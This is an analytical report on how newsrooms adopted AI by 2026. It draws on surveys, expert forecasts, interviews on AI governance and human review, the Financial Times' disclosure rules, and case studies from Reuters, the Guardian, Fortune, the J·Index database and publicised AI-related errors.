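The study also asked about AI in daily production, and 78% of respondents used it in some way for transcription and translation. For most other tasks the share was between 21% and 40%, with the lowest figures for work close to publication, such as drafting and making images. Few newsrooms let AI run a task by itself. Only 10% described their use as "fully agentic" for transcription and translation, and no more than 4% did for anything else. A few months earlier, three-quarters of Newman's leaders had predicted a large effect from agents. That prediction is compatible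 with these figures because it concerns the future, but it would be misleading to read the leaders' expectations as a description of newsrooms in 2026.

FT Strategies has a commercial interest in the results. As a consultancy, it makes money by helping organisations close gaps, and the study finds gaps in strategy, audience trust, capability and skills. That is a reason to check the headline findings against the details, though not to distrust the counts, which are published with the wording of each question and the number of people who answered it. For example, the finding that 61% of newsrooms offer no formal training covers new skills in general, including short-form video, and appears to include newsrooms that train people as the need arises.

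In the survey, 52% of respondents named cultural resistance as a barrier to wider AI use, and 61% named a lack of technical skills. Respondents could choose several barriers, and only 216 of the 448 newsrooms answered the question. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026), written for Press Gazette in association with FT Strategies, incorrectly reported that 52% saw cultural resistance as the biggest barrier.

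### Seventeen forecasts for 2026

At the start of the year, the Reuters Institute asked 17 experts how AI would change the news in 2026 and invited its readers to send in their own ideas. *How will AI reshape the news in 2026?* sorts the replies into five themes. Six experts wrote about people increasingly getting news through AI, six about new skills and infrastructure for newsrooms, two about verification, two about data journalism and one about agents.

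These exercises draw on overlapping groups of people. Gina Chua of the news site Semafor, one of the 17, also sat on the advisory board of the FT Strategies study, as did Jim Egan, a senior research associate at the Institute. Agreement between the exercises is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

The forecasts about traffic have been the most accurate. Olle Zachrison of BBC News expected AI-powered browsers and AI modes on phones and other devices to speed up the decline in search referrals. It did speed up, though Chartbeat's data can't show whether AI-powered browsers contributed. Chua expected traffic to news sites to keep falling. Visits from search did fall, as did visits to the biggest American sites by Similarweb's estimates, but the decline was less clear for Chartbeat's clients as a whole.

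Predictions about how newsrooms would change look premature. Sonali Verma of the trade body INMA thought that using AI for efficiency would become "old hat" as attention turned to new products and revenue, but in the spring time saved was still the most common yardstick. Sannuta Raghu, who leads an AI lab at the Indian publisher Scroll Media, predicted that the idea of one article equalling one story would collapse, but 64% of newsrooms in the FT Strategies study still designed their journalism for a single legacy channel and then adapted it for others. Several people hoped for investment in training and infrastructure, yet only 14% of newsroom leaders were very or extremely confident that their technology would meet future needs. All of this evidence dates from the first four months of the year, so it can show that change started slowly, but it is too early to show that the predictions were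 wrong.

David Caswell, a consultant, made the most specific claim about agents. He argued that the gains from automating single tasks had been underwhelming, and that in 2026 more newsrooms would hand whole workflows to systems that can plan and carry out many steps. The Reuters Institute has reported on some newsrooms in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use agents to research, write and fact-check. But even a small increase would make his prediction true, and without a figure for 2025 to compare with the 4% and 10% of the following spring, nobody can say how fast the practice is growing.

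The two data journalists described what was already happening. Martin Stabe of the *Financial Times* said that specialist teams now routinely used language models to classify documents, and that the scarce resource was fresh data to search. Jaemark Tordecilla, a Filipino journalist and media adviser, described using AI during a 2025 corruption scandal over flood defences to write a script that collected data from a government website. He published the data as a spreadsheet, which news outlets used for investigations and members of the public loaded into ChatGPT to ask about their own areas.

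The forecast that demand for verification will rise is the hardest to test, and it was more popular with the Institute's readers than with its experts. Joshua Ogawa of the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* thought that news organisations would finally invest in tools and skills for authenticating pictures. He said adoption had been painfully slow for C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a record of origin and edits to an image or video. Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard, predicted a market for verification. She argued that audiences can't learn to spot fakes, so they will leave the job to someone else, and some will pay for a quick and credible answer about whether something is real.

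Ogawa forecasts what newsrooms will spend and Fang forecasts what readers will buy, but an increase in fakes doesn't by itself imply either. More synthetic video creates a need for checking, but people may respond by trusting nothing or by asking a free chatbot. Testing Fang's forecast would require counting paying customers for verification services, and testing Ogawa's would require comparing newsroom budgets or C2PA adoption over time.

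The FT Strategies study comes closest to measuring how many leaders prioritise verification skills. When leaders chose up to three skills to prioritise for the future, 56% picked "tech-enabled journalism". That category includes open-source intelligence, which journalists use to establish where and when a video was filmed, but also writing prompts for chatbots, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 56% had verification in mind.

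## Interviews with managers on rules for AI in newsrooms

In August 2026 the Reuters Institute published *From guidelines to architecture*, an article by Ramaa Sharma, a consultant and former BBC executive. Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries about how news organisations control their use of AI. In almost all the newsrooms, the main safeguard was a person who checked the AI's output, and several interviewees doubted that human checking could keep up.

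Sharma concludes that written guidelines and a promise of human review are no longer enough. News organisations should keep both, but also build their standards into their software, contracts and data, so that they don't depend on someone catching every error. For example, editors may forget a guideline against promoting too much violent crime, so a news organisation could also use a recommendation system that cannot select such stories.

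In some newsrooms, journalists use ChatGPT and similar tools without a formal policy, often because nobody has the time or money to write one. Others have guidelines, a committee drawn from several departments and a requirement for human review. A few large organisations, including the BBC, the Finnish broadcaster YLE and Czech Television, employ people whose main job is the responsible use of AI.

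Interviews like these are good for learning why a newsroom adopted a measure, how its managers think mistakes happen and where they disagree. Like the Institute's invited panels, they can't show how common a measure is or whether it works. Finding out whether it prevents errors would require counting errors before and after, and none of the managers Sharma quotes gives such a count. Surveys are better for estimating how common written rules are, and their results vary a lot by place. About 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in late 2024 that their newsroom had no AI policy, according to CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology. Among the British journalists who answered Thurman and colleagues' survey, 60% had at least some guidelines.

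### Why human review weakens as output grows

The first difficulty is the volume of items to check. Suppose AI makes a mistake in one item out of 20, and an editor catches nine mistakes out of ten. In 1,000 items there will be 50 mistakes, and five will reach readers. In 10,000 items, 50 will reach readers if the editor still catches nine in ten, and 150 if hurrying lowers that to seven in ten.

Some products publish too much for this kind of review. Martin Schori, formerly of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, says in an interview for CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that the paper's chatbot has answered seven or eight million questions. Reading seven million answers at 30 seconds each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The Norwegian newspaper VG has launched VG X, an app in which AI groups the paper's articles and videos into stories and updates the summaries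 around the clock. AI manages the app almost entirely, although editors can ask it for changes, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026).

Fatigue makes the problem worse. Sannuta Raghu of the Indian publisher Scroll told Sharma that staff feel they must check AI-assisted copy very closely, even copy they would otherwise have happily published. People also tend to relax when a text reads well. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television pointed out that it is easy not to open the citations that come with an AI answer.

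Sharma links this to "cognitive surrender", a term that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania introduced in a 2026 working paper for the habit of leaving one's judgement to an AI. In their three studies, with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and became more confident anyway. Editors may do better than the participants because it is their job to doubt what they read, but an editor near the end of a long queue of fluent copy is in much the same situation.

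*Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, by Steigenberger, explains that IPSO, which regulates much of the British press, applies its code to everything its members publish, whatever tools they used. That makes publishers responsible for AI-generated content, but responsibility within a newsroom is less clear. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at YLE, said the work of governing AI falls to middle managers who are already overloaded. They may not have chosen the tool, and they usually can't change it. Matthew DeFour of Wisconsin Watch told CJR that the Wisconsin State Journal had fired a journalist over a story with an AI-invented business, owner and quotation. The firing assigned blame but didn't give editors a way to catch similar errors.

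European law now gives publishers another reason to say that a person has reviewed a text. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Both a quick skim and a careful check of every source could count as review. Macurova Krizova, who took part in working groups on the EU's code of practice for labelling AI content, doubts that the exemption will work well in practice.

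Many newsrooms use AI systems that they don't own and can't inspect. A reviewer can correct a sentence, but can't find out why the model wrote it or whether the supplier recently changed the model. CNTI says that newsroom policies rarely cover how to buy AI tools, even though the tools' algorithms may subtly influence editorial decisions.

Ole Reissmann, director of AI at the German magazine Der Spiegel, said that outside AI systems take pieces of the magazine's journalism and reassemble them in ways it doesn't control, and that the system then "attaches our name and our brand to it". He said of the magazine's reaction, "We scream." More review at Der Spiegel wouldn't help, because the reassembly happens after publication. An AI answer can be wrong even when the article it draws on is accurate, and the magazine may never see that answer.

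### What newsrooms are adding to human review

The Danish publisher JP/Politikens has a "values compass", which came out of a project with university researchers between 2020 and 2024. With it, a publisher defines its purpose before choosing any technology, then works out what that purpose implies for its readers, journalism, business and technology. Kasper Lindskow, the company's head of AI, gave examples of the company's rules in the Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*. His team had built software to predict the emotions an article would stir up, but banned its recommendation systems from using those predictions. The systems also can't recommend certain types of article, such as those on violent crime, and can recommend only a limited number on some other topics.

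This is the clearest example of a principle built into a system's design. The approach works best for publishers that build their own systems, since an outside supplier may have designed its product to maximise revenue. Lindskow acknowledged that building in-house is demanding and that publishers can't build some generative models themselves.

Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, bought its chatbot for migrants and made safeguards part of the deal. It chose the technology arm of Maldita, its Spanish partner, as the supplier, partly because European data protection rules would apply. It also negotiated regular automated testing by the supplier, and runs its own evaluations every two weeks. The chatbot draws only on selected official sources and Factchequeado's own journalism. A small newsroom could copy this more easily than the Danish approach, although it would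 have less bargaining power with OpenAI or Google than with a partner.

The BBC has an organisation-wide team for responsible AI, led by James Fletcher. It handles risk, policy and system evaluation, while a separate editorial policy unit remains in charge of editorial principles. Fletcher wants staff to make most decisions about AI themselves and ask the team for help when they need it, as they already do with editorial risks. Czech Television appointed Macurova Krizova, an intellectual property lawyer, as its first responsible AI and strategy officer in January 2026. Its new division for strategy and AI had got its first director two months earlier, according to the broadcaster's profile of the director, *Alena Obermann Müllerová*.

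Editors can take their concerns to dedicated staff, but having such staff doesn't guarantee that practice follows policy. Cools's *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, based on 22 interviews from 2023, found a gap between the BBC's stated AI principles and what people there did. The interviews are three years old, so the gap may have narrowed.

Scroll limits how much AI-assisted work its staff have to review. Of these measures, the limit addresses fatigue most directly, and it is the only one that deliberately gives up some of the output AI makes possible. A publisher that introduced AI mainly to save time may find such a limit hard to accept.

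Fletcher and Lindskow also recommend looking for patterns across large amounts of output. An editor who reads one translation can't tell whether the software favours male pronouns, but the pattern would show up in 10,000 translations. Such checks are much less useful for catching one invented quotation, so they can't replace reading individual items.

Scroll is also changing how it stores its journalism. Raghu's *Introducing the News Atom* proposes storing each sentence of a story as a separate record with 15 fields. One field identifies the kind of knowledge the sentence contains, such as an action, a reaction or background. Others cover where it came from, how it was reviewed and on what terms others may use it. An outside AI system that takes a sentence could then also take its attribution and date. This partly answers Reissmann's worry, but only if AI companies read the labels and respect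 them. An LLM also does the labelling, with human review "as required", which again leaves open who checks the AI. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, is looking into whether the scheme could become a standard.

*Der Spiegel* is working with companies including Google on how AI products select, credit and present its journalism. *The Economist* is experimenting with versions of its articles for AI agents, and more than 30 media organisations have joined a coalition called Spur to set common standards for dealing with AI platforms. These efforts address the one problem that newsrooms can't fix internally, but they are also the least certain to succeed because they depend on what much larger companies agree to.

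### How the *Financial Times* decides what to tell readers

Outsiders can't see several of these measures, and a publisher still has to decide when to tell readers that it has used AI. In *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, Lohn and Simon (2025) studied how the *Financial Times* makes that decision, using internal documents and 13 interviews with 12 people, held between May and July 2025. The study describes all 12 as senior managers, but its table lists five as individual contributors.

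Liz Lohn, who was in charge of AI products at the newspaper, interviewed colleagues about a programme that Lohn helped to run. This gave the study access that an outsider would struggle to get, but it may have made some interviewees less frank. Felix Simon, of the Reuters Institute, provided the outside check. The newspaper could review the final draft to protect confidential information but had no other say in the study.

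Under the newspaper's rule, disclosure should be more prominent when a system acts more independently and editors oversee it less. Disclosure also depends on the size of AI's contribution and its effect on readers. A panel reviews each proposed use and advises on disclosure. The internal guidelines say, "When in doubt, disclosure is the default option."

AskFT, a chatbot that answers readers' questions from the newspaper's archive, gets a strong disclaimer under this rule because no journalist sees an answer before the reader does. The chatbot has its own page, which identifies it as an AI system and names Anthropic as the provider. By contrast, the team that makes articles easier to find on search engines uses AI without telling readers, since the output doesn't go directly to them.

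The rule is harder to apply to the AI-written bullet points that summarise some articles, which have a weaker label than AskFT. Under the rule, a summary that nobody has checked needs a more prominent label than one an editor has approved. According to one passage of the study, no journalist reviews the bullet points before publication, but according to others, journalists review or edit them. The newspaper was introducing a feature that removed human review during the study, so the arrangements for the summaries may have changed in that time.

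The newspaper considers more than the rule when it decides. Lohn and Simon found nine factors in all, including suppliers' contracts, what other publishers do, readers' expectations, cost and the space on a phone screen. Google Translate's terms, for instance, require a particular logo before the translated text and a paragraph in capital letters after it, however much an editor was involved.

Some of these factors encourage less disclosure. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) lists several studies in which AI labels lowered readers' trust. In the newspaper's own tests, a few people saw AI tools on a page and thought AI had written the article. According to the business site Verdict, Lohn told a London conference in November 2025 that some readers had cancelled their subscriptions, citing AI disclosure. Isolated cancellations don't show that labels cost the newspaper much money overall,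 but they give it a reason to prefer smaller labels. That makes it more important that somebody can check how much editing a "reviewed" feature gets.

The newspaper aims for full disclosure to its own staff. Its publishing software marks AI features with a sparkle symbol and shows journalists a reminder that AI text may contain invented facts. Staff are also working on ways to highlight the parts of an AI text most likely to be wrong. This could help tired reviewers, but they might stop reading the rest. One editorial manager already expected staff to rely on the tools more as they gained confidence in them.

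### The case for a few lasting principles

Tav Klitgaard, chief executive of the Danish news outlet Zetland, thinks detailed AI rules are mostly wasted effort. "The policy is not at all important," Klitgaard said. "I doubt anyone ever looks at it." Klitgaard told CJR that lists of approved models and dos and don'ts soon go out of date, so Zetland prefers principles and relies on training, conversation and an established editorial culture.

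The *Financial Times* study offers some support for this. One interviewee, who leads communication with staff about AI, guessed that no more than a couple of hundred of the company's 3,500 employees (about 6%) had read its framework for responsible AI. The interviewee described the framework's guidance as quite specific.

At the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, producers of a documentary about Rolf Harris, an entertainer convicted of sexual offences against children, considered using AI to recreate his voice to read his letters. They discussed whether this could mislead viewers, how to explain the technique to viewers and how it would affect trust. These general questions were enough for them to decide to use real recordings instead, without needing a rule about cloned voices.

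Larger organisations tend to want more procedure, because an informal culture is harder to maintain when most of the staff never meet. At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor-in-chief meets every month to test AI tools against the agency's standards, and it can shut a tool down if something goes wrong. The *Wall Street Journal* dates each version of its guidelines and aims to review them every six months. Bloomberg's AI advisory board has members in four countries.

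Principles also go out of date, and Klitgaard said Zetland had already had to revisit its own and would probably do so again soon. They can also be too vague to use. CNTI criticises newsroom policies for stressing values while giving little practical guidance. An editor can't work out from a commitment to transparency whether a bullet-point summary needs a label, so the *Financial Times* also needs a panel.

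The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because some details go out of date much faster than others. Advice on which chatbot to use may be outdated within months, but a rule about who approves a new tool, who tests it and who can switch it off should still apply after several generations of models. Such a rule also makes clear who is responsible, which human review alone does not.

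## Case reports: how named newsrooms use AI

The Reuters Institute has gathered case reports on how newsrooms have used AI, from the Reuters news agency, the *Guardian*, the Colonist Report and the American business magazine *Fortune*. Each report follows a single story or tool, so it can show which steps were done by software, which were done by people and where a mistake could have got through.

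### Reuters and a mass grave in Syria

In October 2025 Reuters revealed that Bashar al-Assad's government had secretly emptied a mass grave at Qutayfah, near Damascus, and trucked thousands of bodies to a hidden site in the desert near Dhumair. The operation lasted from 2019 to 2021. After Assad's fall in December 2024, reporters in Syria took tens of thousands of photos of the security forces' documents, and the Reuters journalist Allison Martell built AI tools to translate, index and search them.

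The name of Colonel Mazen Ismandar, who ran both burial sites, appears 73 times among thousands of documents from 2018 and 2019 that Reuters photographed in an abandoned military police office. His stamp is on papers that track prisoners to one military hospital and, after their deaths, to another.

The Reuters Institute's summary of its conference suggests that searching these documents exposed the plan to move the grave. Reuters' investigation, *Assad-era Plot to Hide Thousands of Syria's Dead*, gives the documents a smaller role and doesn't mention AI. The papers with Ismandar's stamp "don't mention mass graves". The first tip about Dhumair came from a board member of the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. A mechanic who had repaired the trucks led reporters to the site. Two people with knowledge of the operation said the written orders described the cargo as dirt and sand for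 a construction site. Even a flawless translation of those orders would have misled reporters about the cargo.

AI therefore probably helped Reuters establish the colonel's role and trace how the prison system handled its dead, although the discovery itself came from witnesses. That contribution is still substantial, because few newsrooms could pay translators to read tens of thousands of pages on the chance that some matter.

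People did most of the checking of the main finding, and it was unusually thorough. Reporters spoke to 13 people with direct knowledge of the transfer and analysed more than 500 satellite images, which showed trenches opening at Qutayfah as new ones appeared at Dhumair. They then commissioned drone flights that took nearly 5,000 photographs of the two sites. Forensic geologists used the photographs to compare soil colours, Reuters (2025) explained in an article on its methods. The disturbed earth at Dhumair was redder and darker than the ground around it, as would be expected if it contained subsoil from Qutayfah. An archaeologist who had worked on the mass graves at Srebrenica reviewed the method and said only soil samples could confirm the link scientifically. Reuters took no samples, to avoid disturbing a possible crime scene.

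Syrian police have since referred a report on Dhumair to a district attorney, and Reuters reports that exhumations are scheduled for 2027. The exhumations should show how many people are buried there.

What software can extract from an archive also depends on how its creators kept it. The Damascus Dossier, a separate investigation, used leaked photographs of people whom the Assad government had tortured and killed. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the method had three stages, the first of which was to extract the data stored in each image file and analyse the folders the images came from. The regime had catalogued its own crimes, so many pictures also carried labels with a victim's number and the unit responsible, whereas Ismandar's superiors were more careful about what they wrote down.

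### A century of speeches about immigration

The *Guardian* used AI to study whether members of the British Parliament had become more hostile to immigration. Its journalists also wanted to know whether anyone could fairly compare recent debates with those of the 1950s and 1960s. Its data journalists and data scientists worked with researchers from University College London. The collaboration lasted two years, according to a conference abstract by Anna Vissens, the newspaper's head of data science (Vissens, 2026, *How the Guardian measured rhetorics toward immigration in Parliament*).

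The team built its own model to separate feelings about immigration from heated political language in general. Off-the-shelf sentiment analysis software, which scores text as positive or negative, would have been a poor choice. For example, an MP who angrily accuses the government of cruelty to refugees uses many negative words while defending immigration.

A model of this kind learns from labelled examples, such as speeches marked as favourable or hostile to immigration. Labelling, also called annotation, is slow, and two people may disagree about the same speech. The team tested whether using LLMs to help made labelling faster and more consistent without making the results less reliable. They then validated their own model and applied it to a hundred years of debates. Moran said building and tuning the model took more than a year and accounted for most of the work.

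Testing the labels mattered because the custom model would learn any mistakes in them. If an LLM interprets a phrase from 1955 by its modern meaning, and so labels an ordinary speech as hostile, the custom model would repeat the error across the decade. The graph would then show too small a change between the 1950s and today. Adding more speeches wouldn't help, since the model would mislabel them in the same way.

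The *Guardian* published the results in February 2026. According to the story's opening, quoted in *How rightwing rhetoric has risen sharply in the UK parliament* (Pam, 2026), Labour and Conservative MPs were speaking about immigration with more hostility than at almost any other time in the past century. The biggest swing from positive to negative had come in the last five years.

An academic preprint, *A Century of Immigration Rhetoric in the UK Parliament*, reaches broadly similar conclusions using the official record of Commons debates. It reports more negative language from all the major parties over the last 15 years, with Conservative and Reform UK members more negative than at any time since 1923. It also finds that Labour has been consistently more positive than the Conservatives since the early 1960s. The *Guardian*'s headline about both parties could easily obscure this difference.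 The agreement on the recent trend makes that finding more credible, provided the two teams worked separately.

"This project couldn't have been done without AI," Moran told the conference. That is true of scoring every relevant speech, but researchers could have estimated the overall trend by reading a random sample from each decade. The model adds detail, such as shifts within a few years or within one party, for which a hand-read sample would soon be too small. The work had little in common with asking a chatbot for an answer, and the newspaper published its methodology so that readers could see how the team did it.

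### Floods in Nigeria and missing data

The Colonist Report has far fewer people than Reuters or the *Guardian*. Its founder, Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, told the conference that AI had let the newsroom do more than its resources would otherwise allow, particularly in analysing data and generating content. The Institute cites an investigation into flooding as an example. This is probably *Devastating Floods Leave Nigerian Community in Desperate Limbo*, a November 2024 story that the Society of Environmental Journalists lists among Kevin-Alerechi's work.

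In rural and underserved areas, especially in developing countries, reliable government data often doesn't exist or reporters can't get it. "AI cannot give you data that is not already available," Kevin-Alerechi said. If no official has counted the families who lost their homes in a village, a chatbot has nothing to retrieve. It may report that it found nothing or, worse, produce a plausible number from somewhere else.

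Existing data made a difference in the Philippine floods scandal. Jaemark Tordecilla used an AI-written script to collect records from a government website, and the hard part was getting them into a usable form. In the Nigerian case, somebody had to go and ask people for the information. Even at Reuters, reporters had to take cameras into abandoned offices before the AI tools had anything to work on.

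Kevin-Alerechi concluded that AI can't take journalists' jobs, because journalists can go into the field. That holds for fieldwork, but it applies much less to the many journalists who spend their days at a desk rewriting press releases and agency copy. It also depends on someone paying for the travel.

Kevin-Alerechi said journalists "should not give it 100% trust". This advice is sensible but doesn't specify how much trust to give, and a small newsroom has fewer people to check AI output.

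### Running code without understanding it

The other two speakers on the panel, McNeill and Sondre Ulvund Solstad of *The Economist*, worried more specifically about vibe-coding, which means describing a program to an AI in ordinary language and running the code it writes, often without reading it. "You have to be able to justify every single coding decision that you make," McNeill said. A reporter who doesn't know what the code does won't catch its errors.

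Bad code is dangerous because it often looks as if it has worked. Suppose a reporter has a list of 200 flooded villages and a list of aid payments, and asks a chatbot for a program to combine them. The two lists spell 30 of the villages' names differently. A common way of joining lists drops every row without an exact match and gives no warning. The program produces a neat table, but 15% of the villages are missing. If those are mostly remote places, the reporter may write that aid reached people more evenly than it did.

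A journalist who understood the program would know to count the villages before and after, but one who didn't would have no reason to suspect a problem. Testing the code on ten villages with known answers would also help, as would asking a colleague who writes code to check it.

Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, and a good one might flag the spellings for the reporter. But models can't settle questions that depend on how the data was collected. A village with no recorded payment may have received nothing, or an official may have lost the form. Whoever writes the code has to decide how to treat that missing record, and the decision can change the story.

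Solstad agreed that journalists should inspect the code, but he also saw a benefit in AI letting many people, including journalists, write programs for the first time. He encouraged journalists to be open about their process when they work with huge amounts of data, so that others can find mistakes. Tordecilla did this in part by publishing his data as a spreadsheet. Moran warned that journalists shouldn't use Claude or other models for tasks in which they have no expertise.

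### Nick Lichtenberg's stories at *Fortune*

Journalists at Reuters and the *Guardian* used AI to process evidence but wrote the stories themselves. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, also uses AI to write. A *Wall Street Journal* profile in March 2026 made him the best-known example of the practice, and many journalists reacted with anger or dismay. According to the profile, he had produced more stories in six months than any of his colleagues had in a year (Roush, 2026, *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*). When news breaks, he often uploads a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, asks for an article, then edits and publishes the result.

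Lichtenberg described a wider range of uses in an interview with the Institute, Simon and Adami's *A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*. AI has helped him with transcripts and an outline for long features. It also quickly gathers sources for stories about trends he already knows are happening, and summarises documents such as a bank's research note or an opinion survey. Invented facts put him off at first, but he began to find ChatGPT more useful once he could click through to its sources.

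Lichtenberg is also the main check for errors. He said he is the last person to look at every word, and moves quickly between documents to make sure the numbers and quotations are exactly right. He admitted that his brain sometimes gets tired and that he has had "AI brain fry", the exhaustion of supervising several AI outputs at once. He added that he had worked at that pace for years before AI existed, editing dozens of stories a day.

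In his defence, Lichtenberg says AI gathers the raw material and he supplies the voice and interpretation. His boss, Alyson Shontell, told the *Journal* that most of the stories are at least 50% his. Lichtenberg also points to his time at Bloomberg, where staff could once find the earnings per share in a company's results in about five seconds. Software cut that to a millisecond, and the staff moved on to checking its work and looking for more information. He expects something similar now, and says using AI has pushed him into more original reporting because readers want more than a digest of existing material.

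The Bloomberg comparison is limited because an editor can check an earnings figure against one document, while an article also involves choosing what to leave out and what to put first. An editor who starts from a finished draft may never consider the alternatives. Simon raised a similar concern with Lichtenberg, citing research in which people accepted an AI's suggestions too readily. Lichtenberg gave the honest answer that he tries to be as disciplined as possible, but nobody can verify that. Shontell also didn't explain how to measure 50% of a story.

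Another objection is that press releases, bank research and consultants' surveys are all things that companies want journalists to publish. If AI makes them easier to turn into articles, they could fill a business magazine, however Lichtenberg uses the time he saves. Comparing the share of his stories based on original interviews before and after he adopted AI would test his claim about original reporting.

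According to the profile, AI-assisted stories drew nearly 20% of *Fortune*'s web traffic in the second half of 2025. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the magazine's articles they made up. They did about as well as the average article if they were 20% of the total, but only half as well if they were 40%. When Simon and Adami asked whether such articles bring in subscribers, Lichtenberg said it had been working for the magazine but he didn't want to give away trade secrets. *Fortune* had laid off staff shortly after he returned in the summer of 2025. He said he found it hard to see a connection, and that it wasn't his place to comment.

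### Why the *Guardian* has no public chatbot

Moran used to put more effort into building AI products. About a year before the conference, he realised that the AI tools that most affected the newsroom were the ones any journalist could open in a browser. The *Guardian* therefore made training compulsory. According to Moran, the course covers how the models work, how often they rely on low-quality sources and why a reporter should be sceptical of anything they produce, rather than "10 prompting techniques that will change your life". The newspaper has also updated its AI principles and editorial code.

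The *Guardian* still builds some tools for its own staff, including one that summarises speeches and compares MPs' positions, and a chatbot that helps journalists search the archive. It also shows AI output to readers. On the day of the conference, it launched new versions of its tag pages, which collect every article on a subject. An AI model picks out the storylines running through the articles and gives each one a very short title, to guide readers who arrive in the middle of a long-running story.

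Moran also sees promise in easy-read versions of articles for people who find ordinary text difficult. The model starts from a finished article and follows established rules for simplifying it, so he is a little more confident that it won't mangle the journalism.

A public chatbot would have far more freedom, since readers could ask it anything. Moran raised doubts about accuracy, values and voice, and thought it would be hard to measure the quality of its answers. He also worried about accountability, because no editor would have commissioned or edited the answers, and two readers who asked the same question might get different ones. The answers might draw on the newspaper's archive, but another company would own the model that wrote them, and Moran wasn't entirely convinced that they would count as *Guardian* journalism. He didn't rule out a chatbot for ever, but said the bar would be very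 high.

The *Guardian*'s internal chatbot searches the same archive, so Moran objects less to the technology than to readers using it. Journalists can open the original article and are paid to do so, but most readers won't open it.

The *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post* have both built public chatbots, and there is a good case for doing so. Readers already ask ChatGPT and Gemini about the news. A chatbot limited to a newspaper's archive at least starts from journalism that editors have checked, and it gives people a reason to visit the publisher's site when search engines are sending fewer readers there. The strong disclaimer on AskFT is also one answer to the question of whose journalism it is.

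Readers have put millions of questions to Aftonbladet's chatbot, which shows that there is demand in at least one market but not that the answers were right. Factchequeado's regular evaluations of its chatbot are more relevant to Moran's doubts, because they suggest that a publisher can measure quality. But that chatbot covers a narrow subject, while the *Guardian*'s archive covers nearly everything. To test a chatbot on that archive, journalists would have to take a sample of readers' real questions, check the answers against the original articles, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

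### What the J·Index counts

Most of the detailed accounts come from well-known newsrooms. The J·Index, a free database, covers many more organisations in much less depth. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant and former journalist, started it in January 2026 after noticing that an article she was writing on publishers' AI strategy relied on anecdotes. By September it held 3,326 cases, according to *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal* (Langer, 2026). The Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* says the database covers 142 countries.

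Gorchinskaya finds some of the database's cases herself and uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search for more where a country or type of tool has few entries. Since June, software has also monitored about 20 trade publications and industry sources. She says she checks every sweep by hand. Each case has one row with 20 fields, including the country, the tool's function, who paid for it and a link to the source. The notes on method identify details she has inferred, such as the funder.

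The database includes cases as small as one journalist starting to use a transcription tool. Such a case is on the lowest of five steps, the highest of which is an organisation rebuilding itself around AI. The database uses the OECD's definition of AI, which is broad enough to include cases from as early as 2012.

Only 35 of the 3,326 cases (about 1%) come from organisations that have reorganised their business around AI, and only 348 (about 10%) involve any commercial work or making money. Langer thinks this should reassure editors who suspect that everyone else is further ahead. A catalogue of 160 projects from 2022 to 2025, compiled by Djordje Padejski for Arizona State University, suggests a similar pattern. According to a summary quoted in *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms* (Werdmuller, 2026), newsrooms worry most about AI's threat to their business, yet they have built the fewest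 tools in that area.

The two catalogues probably have the broad picture right, but their percentages need careful reading because they are shares of cases, not of newsrooms, and one publisher can supply many cases. Counting every reporter with a transcription app also makes the most advanced organisations look rarer than they would in a list of newsrooms. Commercial projects may be under-represented because publishers prefer to keep them quiet, as Lichtenberg did when asked about subscriptions, while editorial tools make good subjects for conference talks.

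The database's growth also doesn't measure how fast newsrooms are adopting AI. It had 2,127 cases when it opened to the public at the end of June and over 50% more by early September, because Gorchinskaya and her software found more of the AI use that already existed. She directs the searches to where entries are scarce, so a jump in one country may only mean that she searched there.

The Institute's article reports Gorchinskaya's view that leadership and a public service mindset are key to introducing AI. Her view deserves some weight because she has looked at more examples than almost anyone. But a list of newsrooms that adopted AI can't show that she is right, because other newsrooms with excellent leaders may have tried AI and given up.

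### How failures come to light

The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI system to produce copy, which its journalists then check against their reporting materials. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an article in which they missed a mistake. When someone noticed it, McClatchy removed the line containing the mistake but published no correction, apparently breaking its own policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, disputed this account. He said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

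Even by Farmer's account, the review let through a sentence that an editor then felt needed changing, and a reader of the corrected page would not know about the change. CJR reports that other minor mistakes have also slipped through, and that writers now have to catch errors they would never have made themselves. Managers described the same problem to Ramaa Sharma.

Outsiders can cause failures too. In 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, admitted publishing an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist. Press Gazette reports that nobody there suspected the writer until an invoice arrived under a different name. *Wired* had caught a fake freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before.

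After floods in Gallup, New Mexico, a site called Prism News reported that the water had killed a local resident. Straight Arrow's *When AI reports the news* found that the resident had died in a different flood in a different year. A call to the local police would probably have caught the error.

These failures became public because a reporter investigated, a name didn't match or people in a small city knew their neighbours. Newsrooms seldom announce that they have abandoned a pilot, but successes become public more easily. A newsroom that is proud of a project can enter it for an award or send its head of AI to a conference, and the trade press will write about it. The project may then end up in the J·Index.

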